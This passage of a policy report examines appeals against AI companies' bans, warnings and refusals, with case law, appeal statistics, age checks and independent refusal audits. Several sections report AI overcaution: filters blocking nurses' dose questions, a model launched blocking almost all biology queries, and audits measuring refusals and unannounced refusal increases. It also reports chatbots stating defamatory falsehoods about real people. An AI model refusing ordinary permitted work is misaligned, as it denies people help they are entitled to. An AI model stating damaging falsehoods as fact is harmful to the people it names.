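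The result depends heavily on how much harm a wrongly reinstated user could do. If the company banned someone for seeking help with a weapon, *H* might be $1 million, and the smallest loss that justifies an hour's review rises to about $225,000. That is a reason to review such cases more carefully rather than not at all. If experts spent $1,000 on the case and cut the chance of wrongly reinstating a dangerous user to 1 in 10,000, the threshold would fall to about $13,600. A wrongly banned biologist whose research depends on the tool could lose that much.

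*Mathews* also helps decide when to hear an appeal. A company can reasonably suspend a user first and hear the appeal later if it can restore the account as it was. It should therefore keep the account's contents until the time for appealing has passed, because if they are deleted earlier, a user who wins an appeal gets back an empty account.

Danielle Citron, a law professor, argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the test works badly for automated decisions because working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up slowly as people correct many inaccurate decisions. Suppose it costs $20,000 to find out why a filter blocks nurses' questions, and each wrongful refusal costs a nurse 50 cents. No single refusal justifies the investigation, but preventing 40,000 of them would cover its cost, and a large service could reach that number within days.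 This strongly supports making companies repair their filters, but it doesn't require a ruling for each nurse.

### The sources of the case for appeals

In 2018, human rights organisations, advocates and academics launched *The Santa Clara Principles*, which recommend how internet platforms should provide "meaningful due process" to the people they moderate. According to the Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, the principles urge companies to publish the number of posts they remove and accounts they suspend, tell each affected user the reason, and allow appeals.

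The principles are voluntary, and their drafters were thinking of posts and accounts on social networks. They apply easily to bans, because being locked out of a chatbot account is much like being locked out of a social network account. They apply less well to refusals, because a user can still write the poem that a chatbot declined to write.

Citron's article covers government use of automated systems, so it too applies to companies only by analogy. But Citron found that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer system is infallible, and that warning applies to any reviewer. A moderator who sees a classifier's score of 98 per cent before reading the conversation may make the same mistake. Companies could reduce this risk by having reviewers read the conversation and record their own view before they see the score.

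EU law gives people a narrow legal right to challenge some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. If a contract or the person's consent allows a company to make such a decision, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. An automated ban might qualify if it cut someone off from their livelihood, but a single refusal almost certainly would not. A company can avoid the article by having a person make the decision, although approving every automated recommendation without reading it arguably doesn't count as a human decision.

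Article 86 of the AI Act covers even less. It gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that uses certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit, to make a significant decision about them. If a bank uses such a system to reject a loan, the applicant can ask what part the system played. The article doesn't give the applicant a right to appeal, and it doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot's refusals.

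Neither law describes a good appeal in much detail. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a second, impartial review within a set time, an explanation and a remedy. A separate unit of the company should handle appeals, and people should then be able to take the case to an ombudsman, a tribunal or a regulator. The company should not be able to choose which appeals the reviewers hear, and the reviewers must see the full record. Without these features, the paper warns, people learn from appeals that "process" is a performance.

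These conditions are sensible for bans, where a lot may be at stake, but would be excessive for refusals. A small company could not afford a separate appeals unit for every decision in the table. It could instead send disputed bans to an outside body shared with other companies, like the bodies that settle platform disputes under the DSA.

### Douek's case against relying on appeals

Evelyn Douek makes the main scholarly argument against this approach in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). Douek argues that lawmakers have a misleading picture of moderation, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another as a court would. Anyone who accepts this picture will naturally want to give users the right to a better hearing.

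Douek thinks companies make the most important decisions earlier, when they design their systems, and that correcting individual errors can't govern those decisions. Her earlier article, *Governing Online Speech* (2021), described how platforms had moved from judging each post separately to balancing interests across the whole system. She wants lawmakers to regulate the structures and procedures behind these choices.

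The argument is even stronger for AI refusals than for posts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a student who appealed would probably have lost, because the filter was doing what the company intended. If there was a mistake, it was that the rule was too broad, and any number of appeals could have left it in place. Anthropic helped biology students far more by retraining the classifier than it could have by reviewing their questions one by one.

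Appeals are also a biased sample of a system's errors. Users can't appeal a switch to a weaker model if they don't notice it. Those who do appeal are likely to be more confident, better at writing and more dependent on the service than other users. A company that fixed only the errors revealed by appeals would neglect everyone else.

But better system design doesn't restore a wrongly banned person's account. An audit might find that 2 per cent of a company's bans are wrong and lead it to halve that rate, without identifying which users to reinstate. Citron's proposal for closer quality control has the same limit, and she says only that it can "partially replace" features of a traditional hearing. A law can require both audits and a way to appeal against bans. It can also require companies to analyse successful appeals for common causes, so that individual cases help to correct the rules.

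### Rewording, abuse, privacy and cost

After most single refusals, users can simply rephrase, which is an argument against offering appeals for refusals. But rewording has its own risks. If a nurse asks about a fatal dose in five different ways, a classifier may flag her as someone trying to get round the safeguards, and she could receive a warning. Companies should therefore tell users that rewording is allowed, and shouldn't count a string of similar questions as misuse without further evidence. The argument doesn't apply to bans, because a banned user can't submit another request.

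Explanations may also help people misuse the system. If a company tells a scammer which phrase exposed him, he will change it. But scammers can already learn a lot by sending hundreds of variations and seeing which ones work. Withholding all reasons mostly hurts honest users, who try once and give up.

A company can explain a ban without describing its detection methods by naming the rule and identifying the conversation. That is enough for a novelist banned over a threat to reply that it was part of a story. The company has more reason to be vague about biological weapons, where a small hint may help an attacker. It may also need to delay notifying the user while the police investigate.

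Privacy is a more serious concern, because a reviewer has to read what the user wrote. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, says that OpenAI already pays contractors to read users' chats. She adds that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must tell its users.

A user who appeals can choose to let a reviewer read a conversation, which is different from a company searching everyone's chats. The reviewer should see only the conversations behind the decision, and the company shouldn't use them for anything else. This works less well if the company banned the user for a pattern across many months, because the user then has to expose a large part of their private life or accept the ban.

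Consent also doesn't solve the problem when an outsider complains. In the photograph example, the image service would have to look at the man's requests to investigate his colleague's complaint, and he is unlikely to agree. The service could check its records and tell her whether it had found and fixed a weakness, without showing her what he typed.

The cost of appeals may become harder to control as people use AI to write them. Ireland's data-protection regulator received 45 per cent more contacts in 2025 than in 2024, and contacts in early 2026 were 60 per cent above the 2024 level, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). European regulators attribute much of the increase to complaints drafted with language models. Many of these may be good complaints that people couldn't have put into words before, but regulators still have to read them.

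*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a research survey, suggests that chatbots could handle the first stage of an appeal by asking users for context and summarising their replies for a human reviewer. That would save time, but the reviewer should still read the original conversation, because the summary will repeat the classifier's mistake if the chatbot misreads nursing questions in the same way.

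Together, these objections rule out a general right to appeal refusals, but they do little to weaken the case for appeals against bans. Warnings fall between the two, and a user should be able to contest one when the company counts it towards a ban, because by the time of the ban the events behind it may be months old and hard to explain.

### People whom an output depicts or defames

Third parties have a better claim to review and appeal than most users. They may never have agreed to the company's terms, they can't reword someone else's request, and they often don't know what the system has told other people. In *Mathews* terms, their interest is large, and the risk of error is high because the company has never heard their side.

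In the EU, the GDPR gives people something close to a right of correction. Companies must keep personal data accurate, and people can ask them to correct it. Several people have tried to use these rules against false statements by ChatGPT.

The best-known complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Austrian privacy group noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust its model and pay a fine (noyb, *AI hallucinations*, 2025).

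| Complaint about ChatGPT | What the person wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A man in Poland, 2023 | Correction of false information about him | No published decision by March 2026 |
| A person who complained in the Netherlands, October 2023 | A copy of their data, including any used in training | Settled; the regulator recorded this in May 2025 |
| A public figure, April 2024 | Correction or deletion of a wrong birth date | Moved from Austria to Ireland; still pending about 19 months after filing |
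| Holmen, March 2025 | Deletion of the murder claim | Moved from Norway to Ireland; still there in October 2026 |

UODO, Poland's data-protection authority, said in 2023 that OpenAI had not fulfilled the Polish man's request for a correction. In May 2025 its president expected a decision within weeks, according to Newman's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (2025). *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the public figure's complaint, shows the delay in that case. Austria's regulator first attempted a settlement, then decided four months after the filing that it wasn't solely responsible. The case took another four months to reach an Irish complaints unit.

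The Dutch complaint shows that the company isn't always the slowest part of the process. Ireland's Data Protection Commission first wrote to OpenAI almost a year after the person complained, according to its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). OpenAI answered three weeks later. The person was still dissatisfied, and OpenAI wrote again. When the person didn't respond to a final inquiry, the regulator treated the matter as settled.

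In that case, OpenAI also explained why correction is difficult. It said its training data has no index by person, so it can search for an email address but can't find every passage about someone. It promised to filter the person's verified details out of future training. In the case about the birth date, noyb reports that OpenAI said it could block information in response to certain prompts but could not correct it.

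noyb considers blocking inadequate because the GDPR also covers data that a company keeps to itself. That argument assumes that a false statement is sitting somewhere in the model. Jansen and Meyerdierks, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), reply that a hallucination, meaning a falsehood the model makes up, is new text and not a copy of bad training data. If so, there may be no record to delete. They also question whether every such statement is personal data at all, which in their view depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented the claim about Holmen as fact and mixed it with real details, so his case looks strong on that test.

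Most people care mainly about whether the system repeats the claim to others. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer because OpenAI updated it to search the web when users ask about a person. Douek favours this kind of system-wide fix, but Holmen still has no decision and no assurance that the claim will not return.

Regulators have also achieved more through general pressure than individual rulings. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Italy later fined OpenAI €15 million, the only final GDPR penalty in Europe over ChatGPT's launch, but a Rome court annulled it on 18 March 2026.

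The annulment doesn't mean that OpenAI had complied with the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, and PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) describes that objection as procedural. The fine was mainly about privacy notices, training data and age checks, so upholding it would not have settled how to correct a false statement.

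### When the complaint goes to court

Courts have sometimes moved faster. The Munich ruling against Google's AI summaries, which had falsely tied two publishers to scams, came less than four months after the publishers complained. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the publishers' lawyer sent a letter and an email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process the emailed complaint and pointed to its online form, which the publishers then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

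Google wanted the court to treat it like an ordinary search engine, which in Germany has to act only on obvious violations that someone reports. The judges refused because nobody else had made the false claim, so the publishers could not have sued the linked websites, and many victims would have had no remedy under Google's approach. The judges also noted that Google could check a summary against the pages it cited without contacting anyone.

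That check would be a good minimum for any complaint about a false statement. If the cited pages don't support the claim, the company should block it. A chatbot that answers without searching has no cited pages to check, but the company should still block a damaging claim after a complaint if it can find no source for it. The Munich decision is preliminary and Google can appeal. Google told The Decoder (2026) that it designs the summaries to "reflect" information already on the web, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that appeared on none of the linked pages.

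In the US, people have had less success. Wolf River Electric, a company that lost customers after Google's AI falsely said the state had sued it, tried Google's correction tools before suing, but they didn't help, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). As of November 2025, no plaintiff had won a US defamation case over AI output, according to The Daily Record (2025), though the activist Robby Starbuck had settled with Meta.

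Starbuck's later suit against Google shows how a complaint can matter even where the law gives no right to appeal. He says he first reported false statements by Google's chatbot in December 2023 and wrote to its lawyers twice in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says came afterwards, including false claims of sexual assault. As a public figure, he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and his earlier complaints could help him do that.

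In July 2026 the judge let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* proceed (Adams, 2026). She reasoned that Google might have known of the falsehoods from Starbuck's letters and done nothing, and that refusing to retract a false statement can be evidence of this kind of fault. Nothing has been proved, and she hadn't seen what the letters said. But the radio host who sued OpenAI lost partly because he had no evidence that anyone there knew the statement would probably be false, and a company that ignores complaints gives future plaintiffs that evidence.

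Starbuck's evidence also shows how little an outsider can find out. His figure of 2,843,917 people who received false statements about him came from Google's own chatbot, which may have made that up too. He can't check such a claim himself, but a reviewer with access to the company's records could.

Few people can afford to sue, so a statute should give third parties a cheaper alternative. It should let anyone complain without an account, require an answer with reasons within a few weeks, and allow a second review by a different person. The reviewer should test several versions of the question that produced the disputed claim, because the claim may still appear in answers to other wordings after one is blocked. Blocking a person's name is too broad, since it would also stop true answers about everyone who shares it.

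An individual block is harder to justify for images. To stop all new pictures of the colleague in the photograph example, the image service would have to check every upload for her face, which would mean scanning everyone else's face too. The company should give her an answer and proof that it has repaired the safeguard, but the repair should protect everyone without a register of faces.

Some complaints will themselves be false. A politician might deny a true report of corruption, and if the company blocks it, users who would have read about the corruption won't find out. Companies should therefore keep well-sourced claims available while they investigate, and leave serious disputes over facts to a court. They can block a claim with no source on the day the complaint arrives.

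## How do AI companies' appeal systems work, and how often do they reverse decisions?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users appeal account restrictions. None of their published procedures lets an ordinary user appeal a model's refusal. The nearest equivalent is a form for security professionals whom Anthropic has already approved. Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals, and all three rose sharply in 2026.

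### What users can appeal

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists six kinds of enforcement action: restricting an account, warning a user, stopping someone from sharing content, blocking a search result, limiting access to a custom GPT and removing a forum post. The list doesn't include refusals, and only blocking a search result directly changes what ChatGPT tells people.

OpenAI users can appeal by email or through its support service. But OpenAI says only that it "may" notify them and give reasons, and someone who doesn't know which conversation led to a ban can only guess what to defend. On its help page for deactivated accounts, OpenAI asks for account details and any relevant context, and promises to respond "as promptly as possible".

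OpenAI said in its report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account closures. Staff had usually checked the individual violations too, but software counted them, sent warnings and could close an account after repeated misuse.

Anthropic offers three ways to appeal. A banned user can log in and submit an appeal form to the company's Safeguards team. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold for unusual activity can request a review, and anyone who disputes a warning can send an email. Anthropic sets no deadline for its answers and says they are taking longer than normal. Banned users can export their data while they wait, although Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation.

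Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users of confirmed violations in the product or by email. After repeated violations, Google may restrict the user's access to its AI products or to their whole Google account, which could also cut off their email. Users can appeal a restriction through a link in the notice, but the policy does not mention any way to appeal the earlier violation notices that led to it.

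| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can appeal | Enforcement actions, including warnings | Bans, warnings and holds on organisations | Account restrictions |
| Reasons | "May" give them | General list of grounds for bans | Notice of the violation |
| Reviewer | A person, for account closures | Safeguards team | Not specified |
| Deadline | None | None | None in the policy |
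| Appeal against a refusal | No | Only for approved security users | No |

In *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a post on a Google forum, a developer complains of waiting more than two weeks for an answer that Google had promised within two business days. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how long most people wait.

Companies also reverse decisions without waiting for appeals. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in February 2026 Google restored every account it had restricted for connecting third-party tools to Antigravity, its coding service. Google kept the rule against those tools, so individual appeals would probably have failed.

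People who object to a harmful answer, rather than to a restriction, have to use a reporting channel. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page directs users to a form for illegal content and says a report may lead to removal or restriction. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's reporting system. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 of ChatGPT's answers about self-harm and eating disorders. In two weeks they received one reply, which didn't identify the report it answered or offer any further recourse. Much of the material was harmful rather than clearly illegal, so the test doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the DSA, but a parent who filed the same reports would not have learned what OpenAI did about them.

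### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
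| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. It may also have started banning more people on grounds that are easy to disprove, such as a wrong estimate of their age. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by reason, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

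A change in what Anthropic counts doesn't explain the jump. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported regions, but the reversal rate was still about 3 per cent. The change does make the two earlier periods harder to compare with the two later ones.

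The percentages also depend on when Anthropic decides appeals. It publishes how many appeals users filed, not how many it has decided. If it had decided only half of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June, it would have reversed about 21 per cent of the bans it reviewed. Some of the 42,000 reversals may also have come from appeals filed in 2025.

These figures don't show what share of all bans were wrong. Reversals amounted to 0.37 per cent of bans in the first half of 2026, so at least that share were wrong if the reviewers were right. If bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the number of wrongful bans would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer with a thousand accounts. But some innocent users will have missed the notice, given up or moved to another chatbot.

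A random audit would narrow the range. If independent reviewers examined 2,000 randomly chosen bans and found 40 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 2 per cent, plus or minus about 0.6 points, which implies between 160,000 and 300,000 wrongful bans in six months. Anthropic could run such an audit for a small fraction of the cost of answering its appeals. It now receives about 2,200 appeals a day. If each took an hour, answering them would require 275 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

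OpenAI publishes less data. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for child-safety reports and government requests, but not for bans or appeals. It reports complaints from EU users in separate data files under the DSA. OpenAI classes warnings as suspensions, so a reversal rate for "suspensions" in those files could mix disputes over warnings with disputes over lost accounts. Anthropic's DSA files cover only part of Claude.ai, so a rate from them would not be comparable with the one in the table.

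### Comparison with social platforms

Social platforms and online shops report much higher reversal rates on average. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a rate of 39.1 per cent, based on the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. That figure excludes 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which didn't disclose the outcomes.

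| Company | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5 per cent |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1 per cent |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2 per cent |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8 per cent |
| Anthropic (bans only, first half of 2026) | 398,000 | 10.6 per cent |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6 per cent |

Anthropic's latest rate is close to those of Snapchat and YouTube, but they are only loosely comparable because the platforms' figures include disputes over single posts or products. A reviewer can often see at once that a shop's listing for a kitchen knife was harmless, while a ban by Anthropic may be based on months of conversations.

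A high reversal rate is also ambiguous, because SHEIN may remove products carelessly and then correct itself, or its reviewers may restore almost anything when a seller complains. A low rate could come from accurate first decisions or from reviewers who rarely disagree with them.

Fear of punishment may deter some users from complaining, including those with a good case but a poor command of the language. The DSA allows platforms to suspend people for clearly unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts about 1.5 million cases in six months in which YouTube did so. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process.

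The underlying data are unreliable too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined reports from eight large platforms and found problems with all of them. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Small differences between companies' reversal rates therefore deserve little weight.

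### What outside reviewers find

Independent bodies disagree with platforms more often than the platforms' own reviewers do. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body, overturned 59 per cent of the nearly 3,000 decisions for which it could examine the material, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). For account suspensions, the rate was 35 per cent.

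The suspension figure is the closest comparison to Anthropic's figure for bans, and it is more than three times as high. But it covers fewer than 150 disputes, and people who go to an outside body may have stronger cases than those who only fill in a company's form.

The number is so small because platforms rarely supplied the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions and asked the platform for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules. In most cases the platform couldn't or wouldn't provide the post, sometimes saying it couldn't find it. The centre then decides for the user by default. Default decisions made up 72 per cent of all its decisions. The decisions aren't binding, so a user can win by default and stay banned.

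Default decisions make the outside bodies' headline figures misleading. Maynard reports that 85.5 per cent of outside decisions in late 2025 went against the platform, but leaves open whether users had stronger cases or platforms were too lenient when reviewing their own decisions. Missing evidence probably explains much of the high rate. If Appeals Centre Europe counted its default decisions, its rate of decisions against platforms would rise from 59 to 88 per cent.

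A second dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights, acknowledge that in cases where a platform should have supplied the restricted content, missing information determined 66 per cent of the body's decisions. They also found that users got what they had asked for in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7 per cent of those against Meta.

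Appeals Centre Europe covers six social platforms and no chatbots. To review a user's ban from a chatbot, an outside reviewer would need the user's conversations, which are harder to judge from a single excerpt than posts are. For outside review of AI services to work, lawmakers should require the company to hand over the relevant conversations with the user's consent and to report whether it followed the reviewer's decision.

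### Proving your age

Age checks let people correct one kind of mistake without a full appeal. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use the service. If an updated estimate suggests that an adult is a minor, OpenAI moves the account to a version for teenagers and notifies the user by email. The account stays active but limits material such as sexual roleplay and graphic violence.

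The adult can then send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona deletes the image within seven days and never passes it to OpenAI. OpenAI removes the limits once Persona confirms the adult's age, and no reviewer has to read their conversations.

In January 2026, OpenAI promised that adults it had wrongly classed as minors would "always" have a fast, simple way to restore full access. According to its current help page, however, only adults reclassified by an updated age estimate can verify their age at any time. For everyone else, availability "varies by account", and a fault in the mobile app shows the option to some people who can't use it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* adds that many adults object less to the extra step than to giving up more personal details because a chatbot misjudged them.

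A mistake has worse consequences at Anthropic, which doesn't allow minors to use Claude at all. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables an account when it detects signs that the user is a minor, and reinstates it if the user passes a check by Yoti, another verification company. *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026), a post on a forum for blind and partially sighted Apple users, describes the face check failing repeatedly. The verification link was due to expire after 28 days, and the account held all of Seamus's saved chats. Automated checks like this need a human alternative for people whose faces or documents the software can't read.

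Sometimes another company supplies the wrong age. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in certain US states require app stores to share users' ages with developers. If the store lists a parent as a child, the parent can't sign in to Claude's mobile app and presumably has to correct the store's record first.

Identity checks can also lead to bans. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users can retry a failed check, ask for help through a form, and appeal if they are then banned. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after showing Russian documents. Anthropic bans accounts created from unsupported locations, but a passport proves citizenship, not residence. If location was the reason for a ban, a Russian living in Berlin would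 need to know that to respond with proof of address.

### Access for security professionals

Safeguards against hacking often block legitimate work because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) described researchers whose harmless follow-up questions to Claude failed because something earlier in the conversation had triggered a block. They had to restart the session.

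Anthropic blocks such dual-use work by default but runs a free Cyber Verification Program for professionals who use its Opus and Sonnet models. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Independent researchers can apply, but Anthropic currently offers them only the "Defense" level of access.

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. It suggests that Anthropic looks for public work linked to a particular organisation, such as published research or conference talks. If so, the programme suits established experts much better than students, who may have equally good reasons for their questions but nothing published.

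Anthropic also generally requires participants to let it retain their data as a condition of approval, though it exempts some organisations. A consultant might have to choose between using the model and keeping a client's unfixed weakness confidential.

Even approved users run into mistaken blocks. In an email that its recipient posted in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) told them to report these blocks through a special form. Its team would then "review the specific block" and use the feedback to improve the safeguards. This is close to an appeal against a refusal, though Anthropic sets no deadline in the email and doesn't promise to lift mistaken blocks. Some work, including developing ransomware, stays blocked for everyone.

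The form is practical because Anthropic has already checked who the users are, and a repeated block can delay a whole project. A reviewer who fixes the cause of a block also helps with every later task of the same kind. The same reasoning would support a similar form for approved biologists.

### Reports to the police

Companies publish more about reports of child abuse than about any other kind of referral. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports and Anthropic 15,079.

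Anthropic identified the material in 12,614 of its reports by matching uploads against known images. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming or an imminent risk to a child. The classifier is more likely to lead to a false accusation, since it might mistake a parent's photograph of a rash for abuse. OpenAI's report for 2024 says a human moderator examines what its classifier flags before the company reports anyone, which is a sensible precaution.

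Much less is public about users who seem to be planning violence. OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it receives, but that number doesn't show how often the company contacts the police itself. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests for user data and disclosed data in response to one.

The appeal procedures at OpenAI and Anthropic cover bans and warnings but don't mention reports to the authorities. A user who wins back an account could still be under investigation over the same conversation. When a company reverses a ban that accompanied such a report, it should send the agency a correction and tell the user it has done so. Companies should also publish how many people they report, on what grounds, and how many reports they later correct.

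## Can wrongful refusals be corrected without individual appeals?

Even if AI companies let users appeal refusals, most refused users would never complain. Suppose a service wrongly refuses 0.3 per cent of 100 million harmless requests a day, or 300,000 requests, and users complain about one in a thousand of these refusals. If the company corrected all 300, 299,700 would remain uncorrected, and its filter would make just as many mistakes the next day. If it improved the filter enough to cut wrongful refusals by a tenth, it would prevent 30,000 a day, almost none of which users would have complained about.

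Such repairs require someone to find the mistakes without waiting for complaints. Outside researchers have tried to do this by sending chatbots thousands of requests and counting the refusals.

### Four audits of refusals

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. The test asks each model to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. It uses Wikipedia because the site's neutral tone is unlikely to trigger a refusal by itself. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese.

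Repeated testing also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion pills that week, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge they can only speculate about a connection.

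The abortion figure is based on two refused pages out of about ten. If those ten were a random sample of pages on abortion, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. A single run can also miss refusals. GPT-4.1 repeated the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular test, but when the researchers sent the same request 100 more times, it refused 75 times. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page.

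Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 models from several countries. They asked for descriptions of 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 responses were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.

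The researchers also counted omissions, where a model answered but left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. GPT-4o left out a widely reported crime for 9 per cent of the 310 accused figures in one group of developed countries. However, agreement among a majority of mostly Western models is a weak standard of truth, and models that write shorter answers will omit more.

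In their election audit, Stanusch and colleagues tested the chatbots' public websites in 2024. They asked Microsoft's Copilot 100 questions about the European and US elections in ten languages, repeating each question once. For the European questions, Copilot blocked 93 per cent in English and 23 per cent in Greek. In smaller manual tests, Google's Gemini answered only 2 per cent of election questions, while ChatGPT blocked almost none. ChatGPT also gave some wrong answers, including that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

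*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) is the newest audit and uses data from February 2026. It tested six models on about 200 books that people had tried to remove from US schools or libraries, and about 200 similar books that nobody had challenged. Asking 17 differently worded questions per book produced 40,800 responses, 30 of which were refusals.

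| Audit | Models | Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues | Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in 2024 | Election questions | Almost none (ChatGPT) to 98 per cent (Gemini) |
| Noels and colleagues | 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 | Descriptions of political figures | 3.3 per cent |
| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | Repeating Wikipedia pages | 1.2 to 3.9 per cent |
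| Yu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Plus and Grok-4.1-Fast | Questions about books | 0.07 per cent |

These rates don't show that refusals are disappearing, because each audit made different requests. The fairest comparison over time is between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which received the same pages, but most of the drop between them comes from refusals that gave the length of the text as a reason. These made up about 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5 per cent of GPT-5's. Without them, both models refused a little over 1 per cent of requests. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent about length, refusing one page as too long but repeating longer pages more than 380 times across the test rounds.

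All the models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier. Later models don't necessarily refuse less in every subject. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Newer models also limit their answers in ways that refusal counts don't capture. GPT-5 sometimes summarises the requested text instead of reproducing it, or starts to repeat a page and stops partway through. Dai and colleagues left such responses out of their refusal rates. In the study of books, the models added warnings to 45 per cent of responses about challenged books and 33 per cent of those about the other books. A reader who gets a warning still gets an answer, but a teacher who asks for a full passage and gets a vague summary has effectively been refused.

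### Rules, limits and access to data

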